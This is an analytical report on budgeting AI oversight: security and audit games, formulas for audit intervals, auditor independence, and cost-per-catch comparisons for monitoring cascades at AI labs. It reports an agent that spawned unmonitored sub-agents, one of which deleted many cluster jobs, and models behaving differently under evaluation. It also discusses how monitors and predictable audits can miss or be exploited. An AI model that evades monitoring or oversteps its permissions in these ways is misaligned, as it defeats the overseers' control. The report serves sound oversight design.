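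### When each checker can inspect only some targets

The basic security game treats all resources as interchangeable, but a biologist and a software engineer can't review the same cases. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2014), in *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources*, offer the closest formal match to the problem of unequal checkers. Their defender has *k* inspection resources, such as auditors' time or automated log analysis, and *n* targets, with *k* smaller than *n*. The defender chooses two things:

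- the probability *p*ᵢⱼ that resource *j* inspects target *i*
- a punishment *x*, between 0 and 1, for a violator whom an inspection catches

Three constraints limit the probabilities. Each resource's probabilities add up to at most 1, because it can inspect only one target at a time. Each target's probabilities, which add up to its total chance of inspection *p*ᵢ, also come to at most 1. And *p*ᵢⱼ is 0 wherever resource *j* lacks the skill or authority to inspect target *i*. If the attacker chooses target *i*, the expected payoffs are:

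attacker: *p*ᵢ × (gain if inspected − *x*) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × gain if not inspected

defender: *p*ᵢ × outcome if inspected + (1 − *p*ᵢ) × outcome if not inspected − *ax*

The last term, *ax*, is the defender's loss from maintaining a harsh regime, which it incurs even if nobody violates the rules. Blocki and colleagues have in mind a fearful workplace and the spare staff needed to cover for suspended employees.

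In the three-target example, if the attacker lost 5 when caught, the best coverage would change to 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the attacker's best gain would fall from 3.33 to 1. The third target would then be as attractive as the others, so the defender would have to start covering it if the punishment were any harsher.

The restrictions on who can inspect what also determine whether a new checker is worth hiring. Without punishment, a second reviewer qualified only for the third target would add nothing, since the attacker was not going to attack that target. One qualified for both the second and third targets would cut the attacker's best gain from 3.33 to 0.77.

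To solve the game, the defender finds, for each target, the best plan that makes attacking that target the attacker's rational choice, then keeps the best of these plans. The attacker's payoff includes the product of *p*ᵢ and *x*, which rules out standard fast methods. But for any fixed *x*, the problem is an ordinary linear programme that a computer can solve quickly.

Blocki and colleagues' main result is an algorithm that gets as close to the best possible payoff as the defender likes. Its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the number of digits of accuracy. This bound holds if the targets fall into a few types, such as celebrities and ordinary patients in a hospital's records, or if inspection is local, as when managers check only their own staff. A lab whose reviewers specialise by subject would probably meet one of these conditions. The defender can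 also turn the resulting probabilities into a schedule, which ORIGAMI does not guarantee when resources have restrictions. A simpler version of the method took 81 minutes on a desktop computer for 200 targets and 100 resources.

The model leaves out many of the differences between a lab's checkers. Payoffs depend on whether anyone inspected a target, not on who did, so a reviewer with 90% recall counts the same as a monitor with 50%. The model also excludes cascades, because no checker sees another's flags. In *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) propose using security games to divide human experts and weaker AI models among areas such as coding, medicine and law. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a unified way to model people, AI models and automated tests as resources in such a game, given their different error patterns.

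### What the Los Angeles airport deployment showed

The best-documented use of a security game is at Los Angeles International Airport. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program that since August 2007 has randomised police checkpoints on roads into the airport and dog-team patrols inside its terminals. The US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have used similar systems.

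ARMOR replaced a fixed, repeating sequence of checkpoints that an observer could have learned. *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2010) collected the evidence on whether it helped. In ARMOR's game model, three dog teams on its schedule protected the airport better than six teams that the police assigned uniformly at random. This result depends on attackers valuing the terminals as the model assumes and responding optimally. The researchers tested the assumption of optimal response with a computer game in which volunteers tried to steal pirates' treasure. ARMOR's schedules beat uniformly random ones whether or not the players could see the defence plan.

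Evidence from the airport is much weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints. Nobody knows how many weapons got through, and the arrest figures from other security measures that might have allowed a comparison were confidential. The police also got a larger budget and began to run several checkpoints at once, so a before-and-after comparison could not isolate the effect of the schedule. Security experts praised the system, but Taylor and colleagues found no effective measure of its cost or of how many attacks it deterred. Two of these four researchers also wrote the paper describing ARMOR.

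Kim, Choo and colleagues credit security games with saving the US government more than $100 million. That may well be right, but the figure measures savings on patrols, not attacks prevented. The deployments are good evidence that organisations can run randomised schedules for years, but only weak evidence about how many violations those schedules prevent.

### Companies, malicious users and AI models

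These games assume that the overseer knows how much the violator gains from a violation and that the violator responds to incentives. The deterrence formula also assumes that punishment would leave the violator worse off.

Small errors in estimating a target's value are often tolerable. If the third target in the example were worth 4 to the attacker instead of 1, the attacker would attack it and gain 4. Had the defender known the correct value, moving 9% of the coverage there would have limited the gain to 3.64. At Los Angeles, multiplying the defender's losses from successful attacks by four barely changed ARMOR's plan, though Taylor and colleagues warn that other changes can alter a schedule completely. Mistaking the most valuable target for a worthless one is far more dangerous, because the plan then leaves that target entirely uncovered.

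Companies fit the assumptions best. They keep accounts, they can estimate what a rule costs them, and they can't easily abandon their identity after a fine. Penalties can also be large. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of China's fines for unlicensed exports, which are five to ten times the illicit turnover. If audits always find the violation, auditing 10% to 20% of exporters is enough to cancel the expected gain.

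When audits can miss faults, deterrence requires a larger penalty. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and has an 80% chance of spotting a fault in each one examined. The chance of catching a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three. To deter the company within a single year, the penalty would have to be at least 2.1 times the gain. The book recommends raising the 80% or choosing the eight controls better, instead of adding auditors. But a 10% rise in the detection rate improves the chance of catching a fault by as much as a 10% rise in the number of controls examined, so the choice depends on which is cheaper.

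An overseer of many companies can also adjust its audits as it goes. Das and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions about the audit policy, adjusting audit rates to the whole set of reports has no advantage over fixed, published rates when each party is too small to affect the overall pattern. Adjusting them to each party's own record can help, however. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) models the auditing of firms that run AI models for others. In one calculation, the required baseline audit rate falls from 37% to 14.5% if the auditor checks firms more when they show suspicious signs. With a stronger response the baseline rate falls to zero, but an overseer who relied on that would do no audits if the signs stopped appearing.

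Malicious users respond to incentives too, but their penalties are often small. Suppose that a violation is worth $200 to a user, the only penalty is losing an account that costs $20 to replace, and reviewers miss 10% of the violations they inspect. The inspection rate needed to deter that user is 200 ÷ (0.9 × 220), or about 101%, so even checking everything would not be enough. A lab can raise the penalty by making accounts harder to replace or by reporting serious cases to the police. Users also differ widely in what they want, and some will attempt a violation however likely they are to be caught.

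Violators don't need to do the calculation themselves. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' model of a large population, people copy others who seem to be doing better. Violation still spreads when inspection is below the threshold, because violators do better than compliers there, and shrinks when inspection is above it, because they do worse. This change takes time and happens only if people can see how violators fare.

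Training an AI model has a similar effect. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, treat a penalty as a training signal that makes a behaviour less likely, whether or not the model reasons about getting caught. They trained one copy of a small coding model to write programs or decline, and another to expose bugs in the programs. As in Tsebelis's result, a larger penalty for the programmer lowers the equilibrium rate of auditing, and the equilibrium is not stable. They therefore had a controller switch repeatedly among eight sets of rewards during training, which cut the rate of wrong answers by as much as 52%. Part of the improvement came from the programmer declining more often, mostly on tasks it would have failed. When forced to answer the tasks it had declined, it got 86% wrong, compared with 58% of all tasks.

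The experiment suggests that audits can shape a model's behaviour during training, at least for common errors that a test can confirm. It provides little evidence about rare sabotage, which an auditor may never see and so can't penalise. It also doesn't show that a finished model will behave better because someone might check its work. Kim, Choo and colleagues cite research in which models behaved differently under evaluation than in real use. A model might therefore adapt to oversight even if punishment doesn't deter it.

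If punishment doesn't deter the overseen party, the deterrence formula no longer helps, but most of the other results still hold. The optimal coverage of the three targets didn't rely on punishment, so it still halves the attacker's best gain compared with equal coverage. In the sequential game, the best plan is now to choose inspection weeks at random, with every week equally likely. Suppose an AI agent violates every week for ten weeks, and the lab makes two random inspections and shuts the agent down when it catches a violation. The agent gets away with an average of 2.7 violations instead of ten. This benefit comes entirely from shutting the agent down, so it disappears if the lab detects a violation but lets the agent continue.

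### Why random checks remain useful when nobody adapts

Some violations, such as those from a faulty training environment, stay in the same place wherever reviewers look. Reading the most suspicious cases first catches more of these than picking cases at random, provided that the overseer knows where the violations are. That knowledge comes mostly from past checks and goes out of date.

Suppose a lab has two types of training environment. It believes that 2% of type A are faulty and almost none of type B, so it spends all its reviews on A. If a software change makes 5% of type B faulty, the lab won't find out, because it reviews none of them. If reviewers catch 90% of the faults they read, sixty random reviews of type B, costing $2,400, would have a 94% chance of finding at least one. Taking those reviews from type A would mean missing about one fault there, which is a small loss for a good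 chance of learning that the lab's ranking is wrong.

This works because 5% is a high rate. Violations in agent transcripts are far too rare for 60 reviews to find. Random checks are most useful for noticing that a whole category has gone bad, so a lab should spread them across its streams rather than put them all into the largest one.

Reviewing a small random share of cases also helps protect against a mistaken belief that nobody is adapting. An overseer who reads only flagged cases can't tell whether violations have stopped or moved out of view. For either purpose, a computer should select the cases. Taylor and colleagues note that people are bad at randomising, and a reviewer who picks cases "at random" by instinct may settle into a pattern that others can learn.

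## Buying audits: how often, how deep and by whom

Random checks only sample recorded cases, so they can't find violations in activity that nobody logs. Auditors can find unlogged activity because they start from a list of what the company runs and test whether each item has a working check.

### Eleven months without filters

The clearest published example is the contractor gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers, which the company disclosed in its August *Risk Report* (2026). The Next Web covers the report in detail. The gap opened in May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, and lasted until April 2026. It affected all traffic from the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, and they produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside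 vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic admits that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

The same setting had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so reviewers received no flags from these platforms, just as they would have if every contractor had behaved perfectly.

The Next Web does not explain how Anthropic discovered the fault, and neither does *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the same document on the security blog ai.rud.is. An outside tip in April 2026 exposed another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. Neither account links the two discoveries.

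Anthropic still had the transcripts, so it could search them. It ran one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, over every message people had sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | not reported |
| Red-teaming, where people try to get harmful answers on purpose | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
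| Everyone else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. That is fairly reassuring about ordinary contractors, though the scan was itself a monitor and could have missed some misuse, but it is less reassuring about the red-teamers. Anthropic writes that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts and found them all clean, which is consistent with as many as 34 bad ones in the full set. At the running example's price of $40 a review, reading the other 348 would have cost about $14,000.

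Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its report that month left out the feedback platforms. It also now thinks it more likely that other faults of this type exist.

The August report contains at least two more. According to ai.rud.is, an employee whose AI use wasn't logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents that ran without permission checks or monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, quotes a passage about misconfigured filters that, for several generations of models, failed to keep certain transcripts out of training data.

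### How often to audit

Suppose an audit costs *C*, faults of this type arise *f* times a year, and an open fault does damage worth *L* a year until someone finds it. If the lab audits every *T* years, it spends *C*/*T* a year on audits. A fault can begin at any point between two audits, so on average it stays open for *T*/2 and costs *LT*/2. The total yearly cost is:

*C*/*T* + *fLT*/2

Longer intervals make the audits cheaper and the faults more expensive. The total is lowest where its slope, −*C*/*T*² + *fL*/2, equals zero, which gives:

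*T* = √(2*C*/(*fL*))

If an audit costs $100,000, a fault occurs every two years on average, and each fault does damage at a rate of $1.2 million a year until an audit finds it, the best interval between audits is 0.58 years, or about seven months. The lab then spends about $173,000 a year on audits, or 5.5% of its oversight budget, and loses the same amount to faults. These two costs are always equal at the best interval.

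The lab will have to guess *f* and *L*, but the guesses can be rough. Auditing once a year instead of every seven months raises the total cost by only 15%. If the damage is four times the lab's estimate, the lab should audit twice as often, and keeping the seven-month interval costs 25% more than necessary.

Guesses about catastrophes can be wrong by much more than a factor of four. If switching off a filter raised the yearly chance of a pandemic costing $10 trillion by one in a million, *L* would be $10 million and the best interval between audits would be about ten weeks. Few people would claim to know that probability to within a factor of 100, and a 100-fold error changes the interval tenfold.

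Some faults are found without an audit, as the deleted jobs were. Suppose a fault has the same chance of being found every day and takes *D* years to be found on average. At any moment there are then about *fD* open faults, each of which would do further damage of *LD*. An audit can save at most *fLD*², so it is worth buying only if that is more than *C*. In the example, *D* has to be longer than about five months, and the contractor fault lasted eleven months.

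Auditing on a fixed calendar also misses the times when faults usually begin, which is when someone changes something. The contractor platforms had no working classifiers from the month the safeguards launched, so one test message from a contractor's account in the first week could have exposed the fault. Audits every seven months would have reached it in December 2025, four months before the gap closed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend periodic deep reviews for things that change slowly, such as governance, extra reviews after major releases and incidents, and continuous automated checks on settings. They also want an audit's conclusions to lapse once their assumptions stop being true.

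### When audits miss faults or arrive on a known date

Audits also miss incidents. Anthropic relied on an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts, and the search overlooked the company's January incident.

If each audit has an independent chance *d* of finding an open fault, the fault stays open for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) on average, and the best interval becomes:

*T* = √(*C* ÷ (*fL*(1/*d* − 1/2)))

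If each audit finds only half of the faults (*d* = 50%), the lab in the example should audit every four months instead of every seven, and its total yearly cost rises from $346,000 to $600,000. The total would be the same if the lab used an audit that found every fault but cost $300,000, three times the price of the imperfect one. In general, a perfect audit is worth up to 2/*d* − 1 times the price of one that finds a share *d* of faults. If the imperfect audit finds a quarter of them, the multiple is seven.

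Independence matters as much for auditors as it does for monitors. An auditor who never looks at the contractor platforms will miss every fault there, however often they visit. If half of all faults lie where this auditor doesn't look, the audits act on only half of *f*, and the formula gives one audit about every ten months. The lab should buy fewer audits from that auditor and spend the savings on another who looks elsewhere.

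Predictable audit dates do no harm if faults are accidental, because accidents happen regardless of when audits are scheduled. Evenly spaced audits are then the best schedule. If the lab instead decided at random each day whether to audit, with the same average interval, a fault would last twice as long on average, because some gaps between audits would be very long.

People who want to hide something can exploit a published schedule, as in the inspection games. One compromise is to hold one audit in every seven-month period but draw the date at random. An accidental fault then stays open for about four months on average, or 58% of the period, instead of the 50% under a fixed schedule. After an early audit, everyone still knows they are safe for the rest of the period, so the lab should add an occasional surprise check.

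### How deep an audit to buy

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit of a leading AI company can justify. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
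| 2, moderate | Months; partial access to the inside of key systems, samples of logs, staff interviews | Sloppy practice, cherry-picked test results | Faults in systems the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million a year |
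| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, several teams, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for the developers of the most capable models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when they wrote in January 2026, though they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027.

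The contractor gap shows how an expensive audit can miss a problem by examining the wrong system. A level 1 auditor who tested Anthropic's public models would have found working filters. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for the error of auditing a company's most visible system and treating it as typical of the company. A level 2 auditor would have found the gap only if the sample included the feedback platforms. A level 3 auditor would very probably have found it, because everything the company does is in scope by default. But a person with a list of every platform could also have found it in an afternoon by trying one forbidden question on each.

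At these prices, the intervals between audits are also long. With the same *f* and *L* as before, a $450,000 audit is worth buying every 15 months and a $1 million audit every 22 months. By this formula, it makes sense to run cheap tests often to check that each control is running, and to buy a deep audit every year or two for problems that need expert judgment. Deep audits are worth buying more often if they can find faults that do far more damage than $1.2 million a year.

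Two METR reviews of parts of Anthropic's August risk report give an idea of what more access makes possible. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. METR had much more access when it reviewed the part on AI that automates research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), that review took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and drew on about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on computing, headcount and AI use.

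The larger review disagreed with Anthropic on a specific point. Anthropic's policy sets an early-warning threshold that is reached when the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic reported in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold by July. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which examined the February report with less access, could conclude only that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. The two reports cover different models, so access may not be the only reason the findings differ. Still, an auditor who reads only the company's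 argument can assess its reasoning but needs the company's data to judge whether the conclusion is true.

### Auditors inside the company

A lab can use its own auditors during the long gaps between outside audits. It has to decide what they will examine, how often they will do it and where to recruit them.

The narrowest audits check only whether staff did what the policy requires. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, provides for regular internal reviews of this type and, about once a year, an outside review that covers compliance with procedure and not "substantive outcomes". The outside reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had built its classifiers, documented them and published its reports on time, and still have no reason to notice that the classifiers weren't running for 50,000 people. An internal audit team should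 therefore have the authority to test controls directly on any system, including those that teams consider too minor to list.

Employees can start auditing soonest because they know the systems and don't have to negotiate access, but their careers depend on the company. The usual safeguard is to have them report to the board rather than to the manager whose controls they test. An outside firm is more independent but has much more to learn about the systems. Mixing the two probably works best for a lab, with staff keeping the inventory and running routine tests while outside specialists attack the harder parts. The three-week METR exercise against Anthropic's monitoring, which an Anthropic employee initiated, was an arrangement of this kind.

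An AI model can also act as an internal auditor. Before publishing the August report, Anthropic gave its model Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. The model found the section it examined largely faithful, but more reassuring in one part than the full record supported. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an important incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report without addressing all of them in detail.

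A 24-minute review is quick enough to repeat constantly, but it relies on the company's records, and the contractor fault left no flags in them. The model also has an obvious conflict of interest, stated in its own review, when it assesses the safety of models like itself.

How often to run each test depends mainly on its price. If sending a marked test message to every platform costs $100 in staff time and can detect a fifth of the faults in the earlier example, the best interval under the formula is about two weeks, and staff can send the messages without waiting for the annual audit.

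### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in Gujarat, India. State rules require many polluting plants to choose and pay a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these terms for a random half of 473 plants over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

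In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings soon afterwards, a step known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solids in smoke, when 59% actually did. Reported readings clustered just below the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

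Incompetence can't explain the false readings, because the same auditors reported more truthfully under the new terms. Buying more audits under the old terms would mostly have produced more false reports. In the interval formula, *d* was about one in eight, and because the misses were deliberate, a second visit by an auditor with the same incentives would probably have given the same answer.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so their main comparison can't separate the effect of central payment from that of random assignment or back-checks. They also didn't vary the number of audits. Measuring smoke is much simpler than judging a safety argument, but their finding that auditors' reports can depend heavily on who hires them carries over to AI.

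METR has been unusually open about its own position. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and lists the terms on which the companies took part. They supplied their best internal models and a good deal of private information, and they had no right to approve the final report. But each company could leave the project without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its private information. Each could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

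The most serious problem is that companies can leave an audit programme without readers of its reports knowing. If they tend to leave when the findings look bad, the ones that remain will look better than the industry as a whole.

METR also says that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its decisions. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, dropped some unflattering claims that were neither solid nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no evidence that any of them is wrong, but it says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability.

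METR depends on AI companies for access more than for money. It accepted free use of Anthropic's models for its autumn assessment but no payment, so moving its fees to a central fund would not reduce that dependence. The comparable reform would stop companies from withdrawing access when they dislike a report.

Anthropic has moved some way in that direction. It had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues but didn't do so or redact anything. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a METR team. Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that under the new terms Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

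Redactions can still leave the public with little to check. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated aim of not helping other AI developers is legitimate, but readers who might have preferred to examine the data have to trust METR's judgment instead.

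Anthropic's scaling policy has stricter rules for a full external review. The reviewers must have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff. They should also have reasons to be candid, which rules out teams that depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their income. They receive the Risk Report with almost no redactions and have 30 days to comment publicly, including on whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic picks the reviewers with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, but the rules do not specify who pays for the review.

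The weak point of the external review requirement is its trigger. A review is compulsory only when a report both is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. METR questioned Anthropic's judgment about that threshold in November. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model hasn't crossed it, the company also avoids the duty to let outsiders check. The trust can demand a review at any time, but it had not done so for the August report. METR's reviews of that report were voluntary.

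Copying Gujarat's lottery would be difficult, since few organisations can do this work and a random draw among two or three would not change much. Back-checks are easier, and having a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests in a $1 million audit would add about $200,000 to the cost. If the first team knew about the back-check in advance, it would have a reason to report accurately even when the company would prefer otherwise. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

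## Comparing the next dollar spent on each checker

The hypothetical lab's cascade costs about $58,300 a week and catches 73 of the 100 violations, at an average of $800 each. Catching the 74th will cost more, because the cheap monitor already reads every transcript and the lab can't catch more by extending the same arrangement.

### The equal-return rule

Suppose the last $1,000 spent on reviewers prevents three units of expected harm, and the last $1,000 spent on audits prevents one. Moving $1,000 from audits to reviewers would prevent two more units. The lab should keep moving money between checkers until no move prevents more harm. At the best split, the last dollar spent on each checker prevents the same amount of expected harm.

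There are two exceptions. A checker should get nothing if even its first dollar would do more good elsewhere. And a checker at its limit, such as a monitor that already reads everything, can have a better return than the others because it can't use any more money.

In symbols, let *x*ᵢ be the spending on checker *i*, *H* the expected harm prevented and *B* the budget. The lab wants to make *H* as large as possible while the spending adds up to *B*. The standard method is to look for the point where this expression is level in every direction:

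*H*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) − λ(*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ − *B*)

For every checker that has some money and room for more, this gives:

∂*H*/∂*x*ᵢ = λ

The left side is the harm prevented by one more dollar spent on checker *i*. It is at most λ for a checker that gets no money and at least λ for one at its limit.

Like reviewer hours, money has a shadow price, which is the multiplier λ. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* shows that λ equals the rate at which the best achievable result improves as the budget grows. If another $2,800 would prevent one more violation, and the lab thinks preventing it is worth $10,000, the oversight budget is too small.

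The rule assumes a fixed pattern of violations. *Lagrange Multipliers and the Optimal Allocation of Defense Resources* points out that an attacker can respond to the defender's choices, so the methods of inspection and security games are still needed when the parties being overseen adapt.

### Four ways to catch more

| Change | Extra cost | Extra violations caught | Cost per extra catch |
|---|---|---|---|
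| Loosen the cheap monitor to 95% recall and 8% false positives | $27,200 a week | 4.05 a week | $6,700 |
| Loosen the strong monitor to 95% recall and 2% false positives | $20,200 a week | 4.05 a week | $5,000 |
| Have a second reviewer read the cases the first dismissed | $20,300 a week | 7.3 a week | $2,800 |
| Audit for streams that no monitor covers | $20,000 once | 38 expected over 26 weeks | $530, plus monitoring |

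**Loosening the cheap monitor** raises the number of transcripts it flags from 50,085 to 80,087, which adds $15,000 to the cost of running the strong monitor. If the strong monitor clears 99% of the 30,000 new false alarms, it forwards 885 transcripts instead of 581, which adds $12,200 in review costs. The number of catches rises from 72.9 to 76.95 (100 × 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the strong monitor cleared only 95% of the new false alarms, each extra catch would cost about $18,600.

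**Loosening the strong monitor** catches the same number of extra violations. It sends reviewers 1,085 transcripts, which adds $20,200 to the cost of review. The gain depends on reviewers staying alert as the share of violations in their queue falls from 14% to 8%. If their recall slipped from 90% to 85%, the gain would disappear.

**A second reviewer** would read the 508 transcripts that the first dismissed, at $40 each. They include 8.1 violations, and if the second reviewer's errors are independent of the first's, the second would catch 90% of those.

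**The audit** has a 10% chance of finding an uncovered stream with 20 violations a week. If it does, the lab covers the stream for 26 weeks, and the cascade catches 73% of its violations. The expected catch is 0.1 × 20 × 26 × 0.73, or about 38 violations. The 10% is a guess, and halving it would double the cost per catch.

The cost of monitoring the new stream depends on its size. If violations are as rare there as elsewhere, the stream's 20 violations are spread across 200,000 transcripts a week, which cost $11,700 a week to cover. That adds $800 per catch, for a total of about $1,330. If the same 20 violations are among 20,000 transcripts, coverage costs about $1,800 a week and the total is $650 per catch.

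The lab has only about $1,700 a week left over, so it would have to pay for most of these changes by cutting something else. Skipping 1% of transcripts, chosen at random, would save $583 and lose 0.73 catches, or one catch per $800 saved. None of the three changes to the cascade is worth that loss. The audit is worth it if the hidden stream is small and dense with violations, but not if they are as rare there as in the streams the lab already covers.

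### When the ranking changes

*Reviewers share errors.* This can make a second reviewer much less valuable, as breast screening shows. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, studied 99,013 Dutch mammograms, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's opinions. Of 866 cancers detected at screening or in the next two years, the first reader found 616, or 71%. The second found 82 of the remaining 250, or 33%. At that rate, a second reviewer would cost the hypothetical lab about $7,600 per extra catch and drop from second place to last among the checkers.

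That is probably too pessimistic, because 162 of the missed cancers appeared only after screening and some may not have been visible on the mammogram. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* cites a much better result from researchers screening abstracts for medical reviews. One person found 86.6% of the relevant studies and two people found 97.5%, so the second caught about 81% of what one would have missed. At that rate, an extra catch would cost the lab about $3,100.

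The second reviewer is a better use of the next dollar than loosening the strong monitor if they catch at least half of the violations the first reviewer misses. Having second reviewers reread 50 seeded violations that first reviewers had dismissed would measure that share to within about 14 percentage points, enough to tell 33% from 81%.

The lab could also send only some dismissals to a second reviewer. *Successful incorporation of single reviewer assessments during systematic review screening* tested rules that chose which exclusions to recheck based on the first reviewer's reasons. The rules saved 10% to 50% of the second reviewer's work and lost less than 2% of the eligible studies. If the lab could halve the rereading at a 2% loss, the cost per extra catch would fall to about $1,800. Anthropic is instead tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, after its reviewers wrongly dismissed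 flags on training environments.

The table counts every violation equally, but some do more harm than others, and spending should account for that just as the ranking of cases does. If the violations that the cheap monitor misses are more than 2.4 times as harmful as those that reviewers dismiss, loosening the monitor is a better purchase than a second reviewer. If violations in the uncovered stream do only a fifth of the usual harm, the audit costs about $6,600 instead of $1,330 for the same benefit.

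*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, states that review is meaningful only if the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs does not exceed the reviewer time available. It predicts that AI output will grow faster than hiring and training can add reviewers.

With two million transcripts and 200 violations a week, the strong monitor forwards 1,162 transcripts, but reviewers can still read only 581. The table assumes they pick those 581 at random.

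| What the lab does | Violations caught a week |
|---|---|
| Makes no change | 73 |
| Loosens the cheap monitor | 50 |
| Loosens the strong monitor | 41 |
| Has a second reviewer read every dismissal | 43 |
| Tightens the strong monitor to 85% recall and 0.4% false positives | 138 |

All three changes to the cascade now do harm because they take reviewer time away from better cases. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts first would prevent most of the loss from looser monitors, but the extra flags would then go unread. An audit that finds another ordinary stream adds nothing because the queue is already full, but one that finds the small, dense stream still adds about 11 catches a week, because reviewers should read its flags first.

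Reviewers could instead halve their reading time per transcript and cover all 1,162 transcripts. They would catch more than before if their recall stayed above 45%. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence that patent examiners who get less time per application search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones. This suggests that recall would fall, but not by how much. A lab can also reduce the amount of activity that needs checking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models, during which it widened its monitoring.

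### Fixed costs and purchases that can't be divided

The equal-return rule works best when the lab can add a dollar at a time and each dollar buys a little less than the one before. The lab can buy rereading this way, but half an audit may be worth nothing. Spending the spare $1,700 a week on rereading would catch about seven violations over twelve weeks, or about 0.6 a week. Saving it for those twelve weeks would pay for the $20,000 audit, with an expected catch of 38.

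When a checker has a fixed cost, whether it is worth buying depends on how long it stays useful. Suppose a new monitor costs $100,000 to build, then catches four more violations a week at a running cost of $1,000 per violation. It has to stay in use for 14 weeks before its total cost per catch falls below the second reviewer's $2,800. If a new AI model will make it obsolete in ten weeks, the lab shouldn't build it. Once the lab has built it, though, only the running cost of $1,000 per catch matters in deciding whether to keep using it.

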